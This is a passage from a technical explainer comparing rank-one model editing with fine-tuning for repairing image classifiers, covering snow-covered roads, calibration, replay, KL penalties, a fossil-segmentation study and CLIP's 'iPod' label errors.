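The formula explains why a rank-one update should disturb ordinary keys less than other changes, but the derivation applies to a linear layer. To test whether the rank-one restriction helps in practice, Santurkar and colleagues removed it and let the optimiser change all the convolution's weights, while keeping the same target values. The edit became much less effective, both on the target class and on other classes with the concept. They attribute this to the layer overfitting the few exemplars. That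 is plausible, since a late layer of VGG16 has about 2.4 million weights, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

Bau and colleagues had found something similar in generators. Without a restriction on direction, the edit that replaced domes with trees changed fewer of the dome pixels (41% instead of 49%) and disturbed the rest of the picture 15 times as much. Removing the restriction from an edit that made faces smile produced more smiles (91% instead of 84%) but changed the area outside the mouth about seven times as much.

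None of these tests isolates the effect of *C*. *C* affects the update only through the permitted direction, so removing the restriction also removes *C*, and either loss could explain the worse results. In *Edit at your own risk*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) kept the low rank and dropped *C*. Their "direct low-rank editing" adds a product of two small matrices, *UV*ᵀ, to the layer's weights. They use gradient descent to choose both *U* and *V* so that the layer's outputs for the two pictures in an exemplar become more alike. From this method's performance, they conclude that the original method works partly because its update is low-rank.

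The comparison doesn't isolate *C* either, because Brown and colleagues apply the changed weights to both pictures. The layer's output for ordinary road can therefore move towards its output for snow, whereas the one-layer edit holds the road value fixed. Low rank also didn't remove the conflict between repair and locality. As they moved VGG16's weights from the original towards the edited ones, accuracy on vehicles in snow rose and accuracy on ImageNet generally fell. Their version has the practical advantage that the engineer needn't compute or invert *C*, which can be a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in a large network, though they did not formally compare how much computation the methods need.

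The other ablation concerned the mask, which limits the constraint to the locations where the concept appears. Bau and colleagues had used one, but Santurkar and colleagues got better results when they applied the constraint to the whole image. They suggest that the extra locations act as a regularizer, discouraging unnecessary changes. Away from the road, the two pictures in an exemplar are the same, so their keys are nearly the same too. Constraining the layer to map one picture's keys to the other's values there amounts to keeping its response to the van and the sky unchanged.

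This explanation is also a hypothesis. In the formula, *S* determines both the update direction *d* and the locations where the values have to match. Unless Santurkar and colleagues held *d* fixed, removing the mask would have changed both at once, because the van and the sky would have influenced *d*. Yang and colleagues also edit without masks, but they do it to avoid annotating images, and they don't report a comparison with masked edits.

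## How fine-tuning on a few examples works and why it can disturb other classes

Fine-tuning sets a target only for the model's output label, whereas a one-layer edit sets a target for a layer's features. When all the examples come from one class, every training step pushes the model towards the same label, which can also change its predictions for images of other classes.

### The procedures in the 2021 comparison

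Santurkar and colleagues fine-tuned on the altered images alone, each labelled with the target class. The ordinary pictures, which supply the values for the edit, played no part. Training minimised the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers:

*L* = −log *p*_y

Here *p*_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class *y*. The loss is zero if that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

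Global fine-tuning changes far more of VGG16 than local fine-tuning does, because the three layers after the last convolution hold about 124 million of the network's 138 million weights. When both methods start at the last convolution, local fine-tuning adjusts about 2.4 million weights and global fine-tuning adjusts about 126 million.

Both versions used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight against its gradient in proportion to the learning rate. The researchers tried learning rates of 10⁻², 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ with 500 steps each, and 10⁻⁵ with 800 steps. With four possible layers in VGG16, this gave 16 candidate settings. The best results always fell inside the range they tried, so they concluded that more steps would not have helped. For the real photographs, they used 400 steps at a rate of 10⁻⁴ for VGG16 and 800 steps at 10⁻⁵ for CLIP. In these runs they changed only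 the last eligible layer or, in global fine-tuning, that layer and those after it.

In the synthetic tests, fine-tuning corrected many errors in the target class, but in other classes with the concept it typically caused more errors than it fixed. The gradient of the loss may explain this.

### How one step changes the logits

Substituting the softmax into the loss gives

*L* = −*z*_y + log Σ_j exp(*z*_j)

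The derivative of the first term is −1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The derivative of the second term with respect to *z*_c is exp(*z*_c) / Σ_j exp(*z*_j), which is *p*_c. Together they give

∂*L*/∂*z*_c = *p*_c − 1[*c* = *y*]

where 1[*c* = *y*] is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. A gradient step moves against this, so it raises the correct class's logit and lowers the others, most of all those that the network had thought likely.

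The step changes weights, though, and other images pass through the same weights. In the final layer, the logit of class *c* is *z*_c = *w*_c · *h* + *b*_c, where *h* is the image's feature vector, *w*_c is the class's row of weights and *b*_c is its bias, a constant added to the score. By the chain rule, the gradient is (*p*_c − 1[*c* = *y*])*h* for the weights and *p*_c − 1[*c* = *y*] for the bias. After one step with learning rate η, the logits of a different image with features *h*′ change by

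Δ*z*_c(*h*′) = −η (*p*_c − 1[*c* = *y*]) (*h* · *h*′ + 1)

The dot product *h* · *h*′ measures how similar the two images' inputs to the final layer are, and the 1 comes from the bias. The formula does not include the second image's label.

Suppose the network gives a snowy police van probabilities of 0.2 for "police van", 0.7 for "snowplow" and 0.1 for "ski". The engineer takes one step with the label "police van" and a learning rate of 0.1. For a snowy school bus whose features have a dot product of 9 with the van's, the last bracket is 10, and η times 10 is 1. The bus's logit for "police van" rises by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while its logits for "snowplow" and "ski" fall by 0.7 and 0.1. Its logit for "school bus" doesn't change, because the network gave that class zero probability in the picture of the van.

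Whether this helps depends on the bus. The table gives invented logits for two school buses on snow that are equally similar to the van.

| Class | Change | First bus, before and after | Second bus, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 0 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| Police van | +0.8 | 1.5 → 2.3 | 1.0 → 1.8 |
| Snowplow | −0.7 | 1.0 → 0.3 | 2.5 → 1.8 |
| Label | | school bus → police van | snowplow → school bus |

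The step corrects the second bus, which the network had classified as a snowplow, but makes the network misclassify the first bus, which it had gotten right. Lowering the "snowplow" logit is a repair that carries over to other vehicles. The increase in the "police van" logit also carries over, but it helps only police vans.

Pictures without snow are affected too. The features that enter the final layer of VGG16 or an ordinary ResNet come from ReLUs, so none of them is negative, and neither is the dot product of two images' features. The step therefore raises the "police van" logit on every image. For an indoor picture with a dot product of 1, the logit rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.16, which changes the prediction only if "police van" was already close to winning.

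The learning rate in this example is much larger than the one used for the snow photographs, where 400 steps of 10⁻⁴ add up to only 0.04. But real feature vectors are long (4,096 numbers in VGG16), and their dot products can be far larger than 9. Fine-tuning also keeps changing the weights after the model classifies the exemplar correctly, because the gradient shrinks as *p*_y approaches 1 but never reaches zero. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP's logits kept moving away from the original model's after accuracy on the training classes had levelled off, and that accuracy on unseen classes eventually declined.

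### When the trained layer is a convolution

The example illustrates tuning the final layer, which only global fine-tuning did. Local fine-tuning changed a convolution instead, so it could affect the logits only by changing the features.

The calculation is similar. If overlap between neighbouring locations is ignored, each location *i* in the exemplar has a key *k*_i, and the loss has a gradient *g*_i with respect to the convolution's output there. One step changes the weights by

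Δ*W* = −η Σ_i *g*_i *k*_iᵀ

and so changes the output for any key *k*, in any picture, by −η Σ_i *g*_i (*k*_i · *k*).

Each term is a column times a row, like the update in a one-layer edit, but both parts differ. The row is the plain key, as in the earlier worked example without *C*, instead of *C*⁻¹*k*∗, so nothing reduces the effect on common keys. The column points in the direction that raises the "police van" probability fastest, which need not be towards the features of a road. The sum covers the whole picture, so the step also changes how the layer responds to the van's doors and windows.

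Ren (2025), in the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives a form that covers any choice of trainable weights. For a small step on image *x*, the logits of another image *x*′ change by approximately

Δ*z*(*x*′) ≈ −η *K*(*x*′, *x*) (*p*(*x*) − *e*_y)

where *e*_y is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. *K* is a matrix of dot products between the gradients of the two images' logits with respect to the trainable weights. For the final layer alone, it reduces to *h* · *h*′ + 1 for every class. For a convolution, it can also mix classes, so that a push towards "police van" moves the "school bus" logit of another picture.

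Ren demonstrates the effect on handwritten digits. After one training step on a "4", with a large learning rate to make the change visible, the network also gave a higher probability of "4" to a picture of a "9". Its prediction for a "0", which looks less like a "4", hardly changed. A snowy school bus is like the "9" because it shares both the snow and much of the vehicle with the exemplar.

The formula describes one small step, not several hundred. Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022) note in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* that *K* can change during training because the network's features change. The formula therefore explains the direction of the side effects better than their final size.

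### How much of the damage is in the logits

If fine-tuning mainly makes the scores of the trained classes too high, the network may still have the knowledge it needs for the other classes, and adjusting the scores could restore its accuracy on them. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning classifiers on only some of the classes they had already been trained on. One experiment took a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, fine-tuned it on sketches from 500 of the 1,000 classes, and tested it on sketches from all 1,000. A second experiment used paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 classes, 100 of which were in the fine-tuning data.

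Fine-tuning taught the network to recognise sketches, but it stopped choosing the absent classes, those with no images in the fine-tuning data. To locate the damage, Mai and colleagues separated two decisions that the softmax combines. For an absent class *c*,

*p*(*c*) = *p*(any absent class) × *p*(*c*, given that the class is absent)

On the sketches, accuracy for absent classes fell from 23.4% to 5.3% when the network could choose any label. When it could choose only among the 500 absent classes, accuracy rose from 29.6% to 55.2%. The network had become better at telling absent classes apart but much worse at choosing one of them over a class it had just trained on.

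The gradient explains part of this. An absent class is never the correct answer during fine-tuning, so each step subtracts a multiple of the training image's features from that class's final-layer weights. The weights of all the absent classes move in much the same direction, so their logits fall together and the differences between them mostly remain. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026), a study of making networks forget chosen classes, observed a related effect in the biases. After a ResNet-18 was trained further on only seven of its ten classes, the biases of the other three were much smaller than those of the seven.

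The proposed remedy is calibration, which adds one constant, γ, to the logits of all absent classes before picking the highest. Mai and colleagues chose γ in two ways that need no images of those classes. The first uses the average logit gap, which is the difference between the mean logits of the fine-tuning classes and the absent classes on the fine-tuning images, leaving out each image's correct class. The second, pseudo cross-validation, fine-tunes on some of the available classes, treats the rest as absent, and finds the constant that balances accuracy on both groups. They also chose γ on the test images to see how well a constant could do. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the sketches and the renditions.

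| Classifier | Fine-tuning classes | Absent classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5 | 23.8 | 23.6 |
| After fine-tuning | 81.3 | 3.5 | 43.3 |
| With γ from the average logit gap | 80.3 | 30.5 | 55.9 |
| With γ from pseudo cross-validation | 60.1 | 54.0 | 57.1 |
| With γ chosen on the test images | 73.6 | 47.6 | 60.8 |
| Fine-tuned on images of all classes | 72.4 | 69.8 | 71.1 |

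Calibration raised accuracy on the absent classes above its level before fine-tuning. It also lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning classes, by one point when γ was chosen by the average logit gap and by 21 points when it was chosen by pseudo cross-validation. Neither method was reliable on every dataset. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four visual styles, fine-tuning cut accuracy on absent classes from 65.5% to 22.4%. Pseudo cross-validation brought it back to 63.1%, but the average logit gap only to 44.9%.

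The damage was also smaller in a newer architecture. On the same sketches, a vision transformer's accuracy on absent classes fell 2.6 points, from 21.9% to 19.3%, while the ResNet-50's fell 18 points. The 2021 comparison included no transformers, so an engineer who fine-tunes one may see less damage than it reported.

### A handful of exemplars from one class

A sketch style affects every class, much as snow can, so the absent classes in this study are comparable to other classes shown with the concept, and the same gradient acts on them. But a repair uses one to ten images from a single class, while Mai and colleagues used over 12,000 images from at least 100 classes in each of their two ImageNet experiments. They found smaller gains when the fine-tuning classes were few or closely related, and even their narrowest ImageNet group contained 118 dog breeds.

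Neither way of choosing γ works with one fine-tuning class. Pseudo cross-validation has to split the available classes into two groups, and the average logit gap needs the logits of fine-tuning classes other than the correct one. The engineer could instead lower the "police van" logit until the network gave that label to ordinary pictures as often as it did before fine-tuning. This would need no labelled images. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) shows that a handful of labelled images can be enough to set such a constant, but that detector has only two classes, and the method models the logits of both.

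Subtracting one constant would also work badly, because the unwanted gain varies from picture to picture. In the worked example, the "police van" logit rose by 0.8 on a snowy bus and 0.16 on an indoor picture. Subtracting 0.8 would cancel the rise on the bus but leave the indoor picture's "police van" logit 0.64 below its original value. If ordinary police vans were affected in the same way, the network would start to miss some of them.

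The case for calibration is even weaker after local fine-tuning. Mai and colleagues tried freezing the final layer while training everything before it, then classified images by the nearest average feature vector, which tests only the features. On the ImageNet sketches and renditions, accuracy for absent classes was 36.3%, compared with 50.5% when the final layer could change. On Office-Home it was 69.5%, below the original network's 73.7%. They hypothesize that a network with a frozen final layer has to distort its features to favour the trained classes. Local fine-tuning also freezes the final layer, along with nearly everything else, so more of its damage may be in the features, which adjusting the logits can't repair.

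A mismatch between the exemplars and the real failures could cause further errors. In a test with wildlife cameras, the fine-tuning images came from a limited early period at each new location, and the test images came from later. Accuracy on species absent from the fine-tuning images fell from 25.9% to 0.6%. It fell from 33.9% to 27.3% even when the network could choose only among those species, a drop that adding a constant to all their logits could not have repaired. An engineer who trains on artificial snow and tests on real snow may face a similar problem.

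A correction that works well on the available images can fail on related ones. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) adjusted a ResNet-50's confidence using some subtypes of each class, then tested it on others. On one dataset, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 2.5 to 1.4 percentage points for the subtypes used in the adjustment, but only from 21.7 to 17.8 for the rest. This result concerns the network's confidence rather than its predicted labels, but it is a reason to test any calibrated repair on classes that were not used to set the constant.

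### Adding examples from other classes

Training on several classes prevents the one-sided push. Suppose the engineer adds the first school bus, with its correct label, to the step on the police van, and the dot product of the bus's features with themselves is 11. From its original logits, and ignoring all other classes, the bus has probabilities of about 0.51 for "school bus", 0.31 for "police van" and 0.19 for "snowplow". Its gradient raises its "school bus" logit by 0.59 and lowers its "police van" logit by 0.37. If the step adds the two images' gradients, the bus ends with logits of 2.6 for "school bus" and 1.9 for "police van", so the model still labels it correctly. Both gradients lower the "snowplow" logit, so adding the bus also strengthens this useful part of the repair.

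The last row of the calibration table supports this. Fine-tuning on images of all classes gave 69.8% on the otherwise absent classes, well above the best result from calibration. By contrast, when Santurkar and colleagues used more exemplars from the target class, fine-tuning generally improved only on that class.

An engineer without snowy pictures of other classes can generate them. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated images of rare failure cases with a text-to-image model, discarded unsuitable ones with a vision-language model, and retrained the classifier on the enlarged dataset. They report significantly fewer errors on the rare cases "without introducing new bugs". This takes more work than a repair from three pictures, and editing remains attractive partly because it needs so little data. Yang and colleagues report that their 2026 rank-one method performed well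 with a single cleaned sample.

### Replaying old data

Replay mixes images from the original training set into the fine-tuning. At first they have little effect, because the network already classifies most of them correctly and their gradients are small. If a step on the snowy van makes the network start to classify ordinary school buses as police vans, the loss on those buses rises and their gradients counteract the change.

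Replaying old training images during fine-tuning protects only what those images contain. If snowy buses are rare in the training set, which may be why the network failed, replay will protect buses on dry roads much better than buses on snow. Replay should therefore help most with classes whose images don't contain the concept. Other classes that appear with the concept need altered examples of their own.

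Much of the recent evidence on replay comes from language models. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it can also improve performance on the new task. In controlled tests on models with 150 million parameters, mixing in general text made fine-tuning up to 1.87 times as data-efficient. Models with 8 billion parameters improved by 4.5% at navigating websites and 2% at answering questions in Basque. These gains may not carry over to a small visual repair, because they came from fine-tuning on millions of words of new text rather than three photographs.

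*Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) warns that fine-tuning CLIP on a small replay set, the images it is meant to remember, could make it forget more on other datasets, especially if the set differs from the original training data. The paper's method first makes the set more like that data, then keeps a running average of the weights so that they stay near their original values.

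If no old data is available, the engineer can reweight the new data. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) gives more weight to images on which the original network had a low loss. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this gave the best average of old and new accuracy among the methods compared. This method suits a large, varied dataset better than a repair, where the network gets most of the exemplars wrong and there may be no easy images to favour.

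In the 2021 comparison, fine-tuning was done without replay, whereas the edit used ordinary images through *C*. The results therefore don't show how the edit would compare with fine-tuning with replay.

### Penalising changed predictions

A third approach adds a penalty to the loss whenever the network's predictions on reference images move away from what they were:

*L* = −log *p*_y(*x*) + λ KL(*p*_old(*r*) ‖ *p*_new(*r*))

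Here *x* is an exemplar, *r* is a reference image and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the engineer averages each term over several images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_c *p*_old,c log(*p*_old,c / *p*_new,c), which is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Its gradient with respect to the new logit for class *c* is *p*_new,c − *p*_old,c, which is the cross-entropy gradient with the old prediction in place of the correct label, so the reference images need no labels.

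With the first bus as a reference image, the step on the van raises the bus's probability of "police van" from 0.31 to 0.53, and the penalty then pushes that logit back down. The network had misclassified the second bus as a snowplow, so using that bus as a reference would pull the prediction back towards the mistake. Reference images should therefore leave out the altered concept, unless the engineer has checked that the old predictions were right.

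In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a KL penalty on replayed data prevented the forgetting that fine-tuning at a high learning rate otherwise caused. Lowering the learning rate also reduced forgetting, but training then took proportionally more steps.

Mai and colleagues report results for an earlier image-classification method by Tu and colleagues that combines such a penalty with a frozen final layer, a modified form of SGD and a constraint on the features. On the ImageNet sketches and renditions, accuracy on classes absent from the fine-tuning data was 23.1%, close to the original 23.8%, compared with 3.5% after plain fine-tuning. Accuracy on the fine-tuning classes reached 62.1%, compared with 81.3% after plain fine-tuning. The method prevented most of the damage but improved the fine-tuning classes less, and the penalty's contribution to these two effects can't be determined from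 this comparison.

These measures change what the network learns from. An engineer can also restrict which weights may change, or average the weights from before and after fine-tuning. They can combine either method with replay or a penalty.

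## Repairing a concept that looks unfamiliar

Santurkar and colleagues compared model editing with fine-tuning on concepts whose appearance had changed, such as a road covered in snow. They ran a small test on real photographs and a much larger one on repainted images.

### Vehicles in snow

For the test on real photographs, the researchers made one exemplar by painting a snow texture over the road in a picture of a police van. The edit changed VGG16's last convolutional layer, using 20,000 optimisation steps and no mask. Local and global fine-tuning started at the same layer and used the altered picture with the label "police van". They then tested each repaired network on about 130 Flickr photographs of racing cars, army tanks, fire engines, car wheels, traffic lights, school buses and motor scooters on snowy roads.

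The edit clearly reduced the errors on these photographs, and fine-tuning did not. The repair therefore generalized across classes, and artificial snow can substitute for real snow, at least on roads. The test had too few photographs per class to measure reliably how much each class benefited.

Santurkar and colleagues checked whether the edit harmed classes for which snow is good evidence, such as "ski", by measuring accuracy on the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow. Accuracy fell from 92.27% before the edit to 91.05% after it, or from 227 correct images to 224.

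Three images are too few to measure the risk precisely. If the edit broke three predictions and corrected none, the 95% confidence interval for the share of predictions it breaks runs from about 0.3% to 3.5%. The images were also easy for VGG16, whose usual accuracy is 73.7%. It probably classified many of them by a wide margin, so losing some evidence would not have changed the label.

Why the damage was so small is also unclear. The network may have had enough other evidence, such as the skis themselves. Or the edit may have changed the features of a ski slope less than those of a snowy road, because the exemplar showed snow only under a vehicle. An engineer could find out by comparing how much the edit changes the layer's output for snow on ski slopes and on roads.

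### The synthetic comparison

Santurkar and colleagues ran the larger test on four classifiers: a VGG16 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and a VGG16 and a ResNet-18 trained on Places-365. They tested each network with concepts from both segmentation models, using three exemplars and then ten. For the ImageNet VGG16, the concepts included sky, sea, grass, roads, tables, shirts, trousers and wheels.

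Both methods corrected errors in the target class. The improvement carried over to held-out textures, so neither method had merely memorised the snow or wood textures in the exemplars.

Editing also helped other classes with the concept, often by more than 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning typically caused more errors in them than it fixed. This happened even though the validation images used to choose the settings included such classes. The pattern was similar for both architectures and both datasets.

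A gain of 20 points is a useful result from pictures of a single class, but it leaves most of the errors in place.

Santurkar and colleagues give more detail on one case, in which they replaced grass with snow and took the exemplars from the class "English springer", a breed of spaniel. The table shows what happened to VGG16's predictions on the test images.

| Outcome | Editing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
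| Error corrected | 32.89% | 3.12% |
| No change | 59.87% | 85.63% |
| New error | 7.24% | 11.25% |
| Corrections minus new errors | +25.65 points | −8.13 points |

Editing introduced about two new errors for every nine it corrected. For example, the edited model classified a worm fence as a picket fence and a unicycle as a mountain bike. But fine-tuning introduced more new errors than editing and corrected very few old ones.

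One reason may be that fine-tuning learns little from a picture that the network already labels correctly with high confidence. Of the five altered exemplars that the researchers show, VGG16 had misclassified only one, as a curly-coated retriever. The edit can still learn from correctly labeled pictures, because snow and grass can produce very different features even when the final label is right.

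The new errors also suggest that fine-tuning does more than raise the target class's logit on every image. In the two examples shown, the fine-tuned model mistook an English foxhound for a Walker hound and a croquet ball for a maraca, and labeled neither as the target class, English springer. Two selected examples are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that fine-tuning also distorts features that other classes rely on.

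### More exemplars

Santurkar and colleagues also varied the number of exemplars for the ImageNet VGG16. Editing tended to correct more errors as the number of exemplars increased, both in the target class and in other classes with the concept. Fine-tuning improved only on the target class, and its results were noisier.

The difference makes sense because ten pictures of police vans on snow share the vans as well as the snow, and fine-tuning can lower the loss by relying on either. For the edit, more pairs give a better estimate of the direction that represents snow, because the light or camera angle in any one picture has less influence.

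All the exemplars had the same reference texture, so adding more of them did not add more kinds of snow. They also all came from one class, so these results don't show whether ten exemplars from ten classes would have been better than ten from one.

### Was the comparison fair?

The two methods did not receive the same information.

| | One-layer edit | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures | Yes | Yes |
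| Ordinary versions of those pictures | Yes | No |
| Correct class label | No | Yes |
| Other ordinary images | A summary of features from the whole test set | None |
| Optimiser | Adam, 10,000 to 80,000 steps | SGD, 500 to 800 steps |
| What could change | One direction in one convolution | All the weights of one convolution, or of that layer and every later one |

The difference in the number of steps is probably the least important, since longer fine-tuning was unlikely to help.

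Using test images for the feature summary made little difference, because training images would have given almost the same summary. The edit's main advantage was that only the edit had some information about what to leave unchanged. Replaying earlier training data or penalizing changed predictions would have given fine-tuning similar information. This might have narrowed the gap between the methods but not closed it, because neither technique is likely to help much with other classes that contain the altered concept.

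The edit's largest advantage came from the ordinary versions of the exemplars, which supplied the target for its features. Fine-tuning could use them too, by training a layer until its features for the altered picture match those for the ordinary one. The ablation that removed the rank-one restriction did nearly this, and it worked much less well than the restricted edit. The extra pictures therefore can't fully explain the edit's success. But the ablation compared two kinds of editing, so it doesn't show how much better fine-tuning would have done if its target had been features instead of a label.

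The quality of the fine-tuning baseline also matters. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* showed this for language models, where a corrected version of fine-tuning could handle 100,000 edits. Santurkar and colleagues searched over learning rates and layers for their baseline, but it had no protection for other classes.

The edit's results don't depend on the baseline. With exemplars from one class, it corrected errors in other classes. Fine-tuning as tested, on altered pictures from one class with one label and no replay, is likely to harm other classes with the concept. But the comparison doesn't show that editing would beat fine-tuning if both had the same pictures and similar safeguards.

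### The snow photographs on newer models

Santurkar and colleagues released their code and data, but nobody appears to have published a full replication of the synthetic comparison. In the closest later test, Kim and Do used the snow photographs with three vision transformers from CLIP. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are the same size but divide the picture into patches 16 and 32 pixels wide, respectively, and ViT-L/14 is larger.

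Kim and Do trained on five real photographs per class and tested on the rest, changing only part of one transformer block. One baseline, "Retrained", was ordinary fine-tuning on class labels. Another, "DirMatch", stood in for the 2021 edit but trained the network to match target features without a rank-one update, so it is closer to fine-tuning with a better target. Their method, Class Vectors, estimates how snow shifts the average features of a class and trains the network to undo the shift. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven classes.

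| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 55.2 | 53.4 | 60.2 |
| Retrained (labels) | 55.8 | 55.8 | 75.3 |
| DirMatch (features) | 72.0 | 73.9 | 74.6 |
| Class Vectors (features) | 72.7 | 76.2 | 78.3 |

On the two smaller models, training on labels barely helped, while training on features raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points. This supports the suspicion that the feature target gave the 2021 edit much of its advantage. On the largest model, fine-tuning on labels effectively tied with DirMatch, since its lead of 0.7 points is less than one photograph in a test of about 100.

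Fine-tuning also worked unevenly on the smaller models. The standard deviation across classes was about 48 points, close to the largest possible for seven classes with an average of 56%, so most classes must have been near 0% or 100%. Fine-tuning would produce this pattern if it biased the models towards some of the labels. On ViT-L/14, the standard deviation was only 15.5 points.

More data also helped fine-tuning. When Kim and Do varied the share of photographs available for training, Class Vectors did better below 30%, but fine-tuning caught up beyond 35%, or about seven of the 20 photographs per class. An engineer who can collect that many real examples of every affected class may have little need for an edit.

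However, this test doesn't cover the 2021 study's main finding. Every class supplied training photographs, so each was a target class. Kim and Do show that a few photographs can repair a model's performance on the classes they come from, but they don't test whether a repair made with photographs of police vans would also help the model recognize school buses.

A rank-one update doesn't guarantee that kind of transfer. Ropinski and Kranz gave two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, eight misclassified sketches from one class and asked them to correct the classifier's weights. On networks with standard training, net scores (success minus side effect) averaged between 0.72 and 0.82. Across all the study's tasks, Opus's edits to the final layer were nearly always rank-one, but they changed only the weights for the wrong class and the right one. Such an edit can make a network classify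 a sketch of a horse correctly without helping it recognise a sketch of a giraffe. The 2021 edit could help other classes because it changed features that all classes use.

The language models' edits also reduced overall test accuracy by 3 to 4 points across tasks and training methods, more than ten times the 0.25-point limit in the 2021 comparison. Part of the difference may come from the datasets, because damage to one class lowers the average much more with 30 classes or fewer than with 1,000.

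### A test on fossils

*Improving Data-Efficient Fossil Segmentation via Model Editing* (Panigrahi, Manzuk and colleagues, 2023) also applies the method outside classification, to a network that outlines fossils in images of sliced rock. The fossils were archaeocyathids, extinct sponges that built reefs. Geologists can stack the outlines from successive slices into a three-dimensional model, but a full stack has over 3,000 images, and an expert needs about two hours to annotate each image. The researchers had ten annotated images and used six for training.

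Their network, a Mask R-CNN, confused archaeocyathids with other fossils, especially calcimicrobe. It also did much worse on archaeocyathids filled with red mud than on those with a visible porous texture. On average, its masks covered 25% of the pixels of the muddy fossils and 67% of the pixels of the porous ones.

To correct the network's confusion between fossils, the researchers painted everything except the archaeocyathids the color of red mud. The network outlined the archaeocyathids better in these pictures, so they edited it to process each original picture as it processed the painted version. They changed five convolutional layers, which work at different resolutions, and made a separate edited model from each of the six training images.

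For the muddy fossils, they replaced the archaeocyathids in the picture with porous texture and edited the network in the same way. This edit is the closest equivalent to the snow repair because it maps an appearance the network handles badly to one it handles well. They also tried both changes at once.

The tests used 215 fossils in the four remaining images. Precision is the share of an outlined area that belongs to the fossil, and recall is the share of the fossil that the outline covers. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area the outline and the fossil share by the total area they cover. The ranges show the results for the six images.

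| Edit | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Other material to red mud | 0.87–0.91 | 0.59–0.65 | 0.52–0.57 |
| Archaeocyathids to porous texture | 0.80–0.85 | 0.69–0.73 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Both at once | 0.76–0.82 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.41–0.48 |

The best edit raised precision from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered recall from 0.75 to 0.63 and IoU from 0.63 to 0.56. For a fossil of 100 pixels, these averages correspond to correctly marking about 63 pixels instead of 75, and wrongly marking about six instead of 12. Panigrahi and colleagues considered this trade-off worthwhile because material from other fossils would distort measurements on the three-dimensional model. The edit would have made the network worse for a task that needs complete outlines.

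The scores also leave out part of the original problem. The researchers matched each real archaeocyathid to its best outline and averaged over those matches, so a separate outline around a calcimicrobe did not count. The higher precision therefore shows that the matched outlines contained less extra material, but the network may still have mistaken whole fossils of one kind for another.

The texture edit failed with all six images, although painting the texture into the training images had raised recall from 0.77 to 0.87. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that the edit failed because archaeocyathids and the porous texture look too much alike. The surrounding mud may be another obstacle. The researchers used the annotations to find each fossil when they painted the texture, but the edited layers receive only their input features. If mud inside a fossil produces the same features as mud outside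 it, no change to a layer's weights can give the porous texture to one and not the other. Snow on a road is an easier case because its features differ from those of most other things in the picture.

Using more images did not help here, although it did in the 2021 results. But Panigrahi and colleagues applied the edits one after another, while Santurkar and colleagues fitted one edit to all the exemplars together. After a sequence of edits, the fossil network usually performed about as well as after the last edit alone, which suggests that each new edit largely overwrote the one before. After one sequence of two edits, recall was 0.39, much worse than after either edit alone. An engineer with several exemplars should therefore combine them in a single calculation.

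The study doesn't compare editing with fine-tuning on the same painted pictures. The researchers had fine-tuned the network on the six annotated training images before they edited it, and found its outlines too imprecise. They could have fine-tuned it on the painted versions as well without further annotation, because the fossils' outlines stayed the same.

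## Removing reliance on a misleading cue

A snow repair teaches a classifier to recognise a road that looks unfamiliar. When a misleading cue causes the failure, the classifier can already recognise the object, and the repair has to stop it from responding to the cue. A one-layer edit works the same way in both cases, but its target value comes from the road texture in the snow repair and from the same picture without the cue in the other. To remove a cue, the edit maps the features of a written label to those of blank paper, or the features of a logo to those of whatever the logo covered.

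Success can also be harder to measure when the cue favours the right class. The word "iPod" on a teapot pushes CLIP towards a wrong class, so the engineer can count the errors it causes. But if most training pictures of a certain fish carry the same logo, a classifier will correctly label new pictures of the fish that carry the logo, partly because of the logo. A good repair will lower accuracy on pictures with the logo until it matches accuracy on pictures without it, and the formula for errors corrected would count that drop as damage.

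Fine-tuning on labels is poorly suited to removing reliance on a cue that favours the right class. The classifier already labels pictures containing the cue correctly and with high confidence, so they produce almost no gradient. Pictures without the cue produce a larger gradient, but it raises the score of the class without specifically weakening the cue's influence.

### Objects labelled "iPod"

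Santurkar and colleagues tested cue removal on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The six objects with handwritten labels were a teapot, a mug, a flower pot, toilet tissue, a vase and a wine bottle. They tried two exemplars, one at a time, which were the photograph of the labelled teapot and an ImageNet picture of a can opener with the typed word pasted onto it. They made the ordinary version of each by covering the word with a white patch.

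The edit fixed all the errors with either exemplar and only slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures. The can opener is the more informative case because the edit had to carry over from typed to handwritten text and to objects not used in the edit.

Local fine-tuning fixed only some of the errors. Global fine-tuning fixed most of them, but only with certain settings. It also made the model associate the word "iPod" with "teapot", the class of the exemplar, and significantly reduced its accuracy on real iPods.

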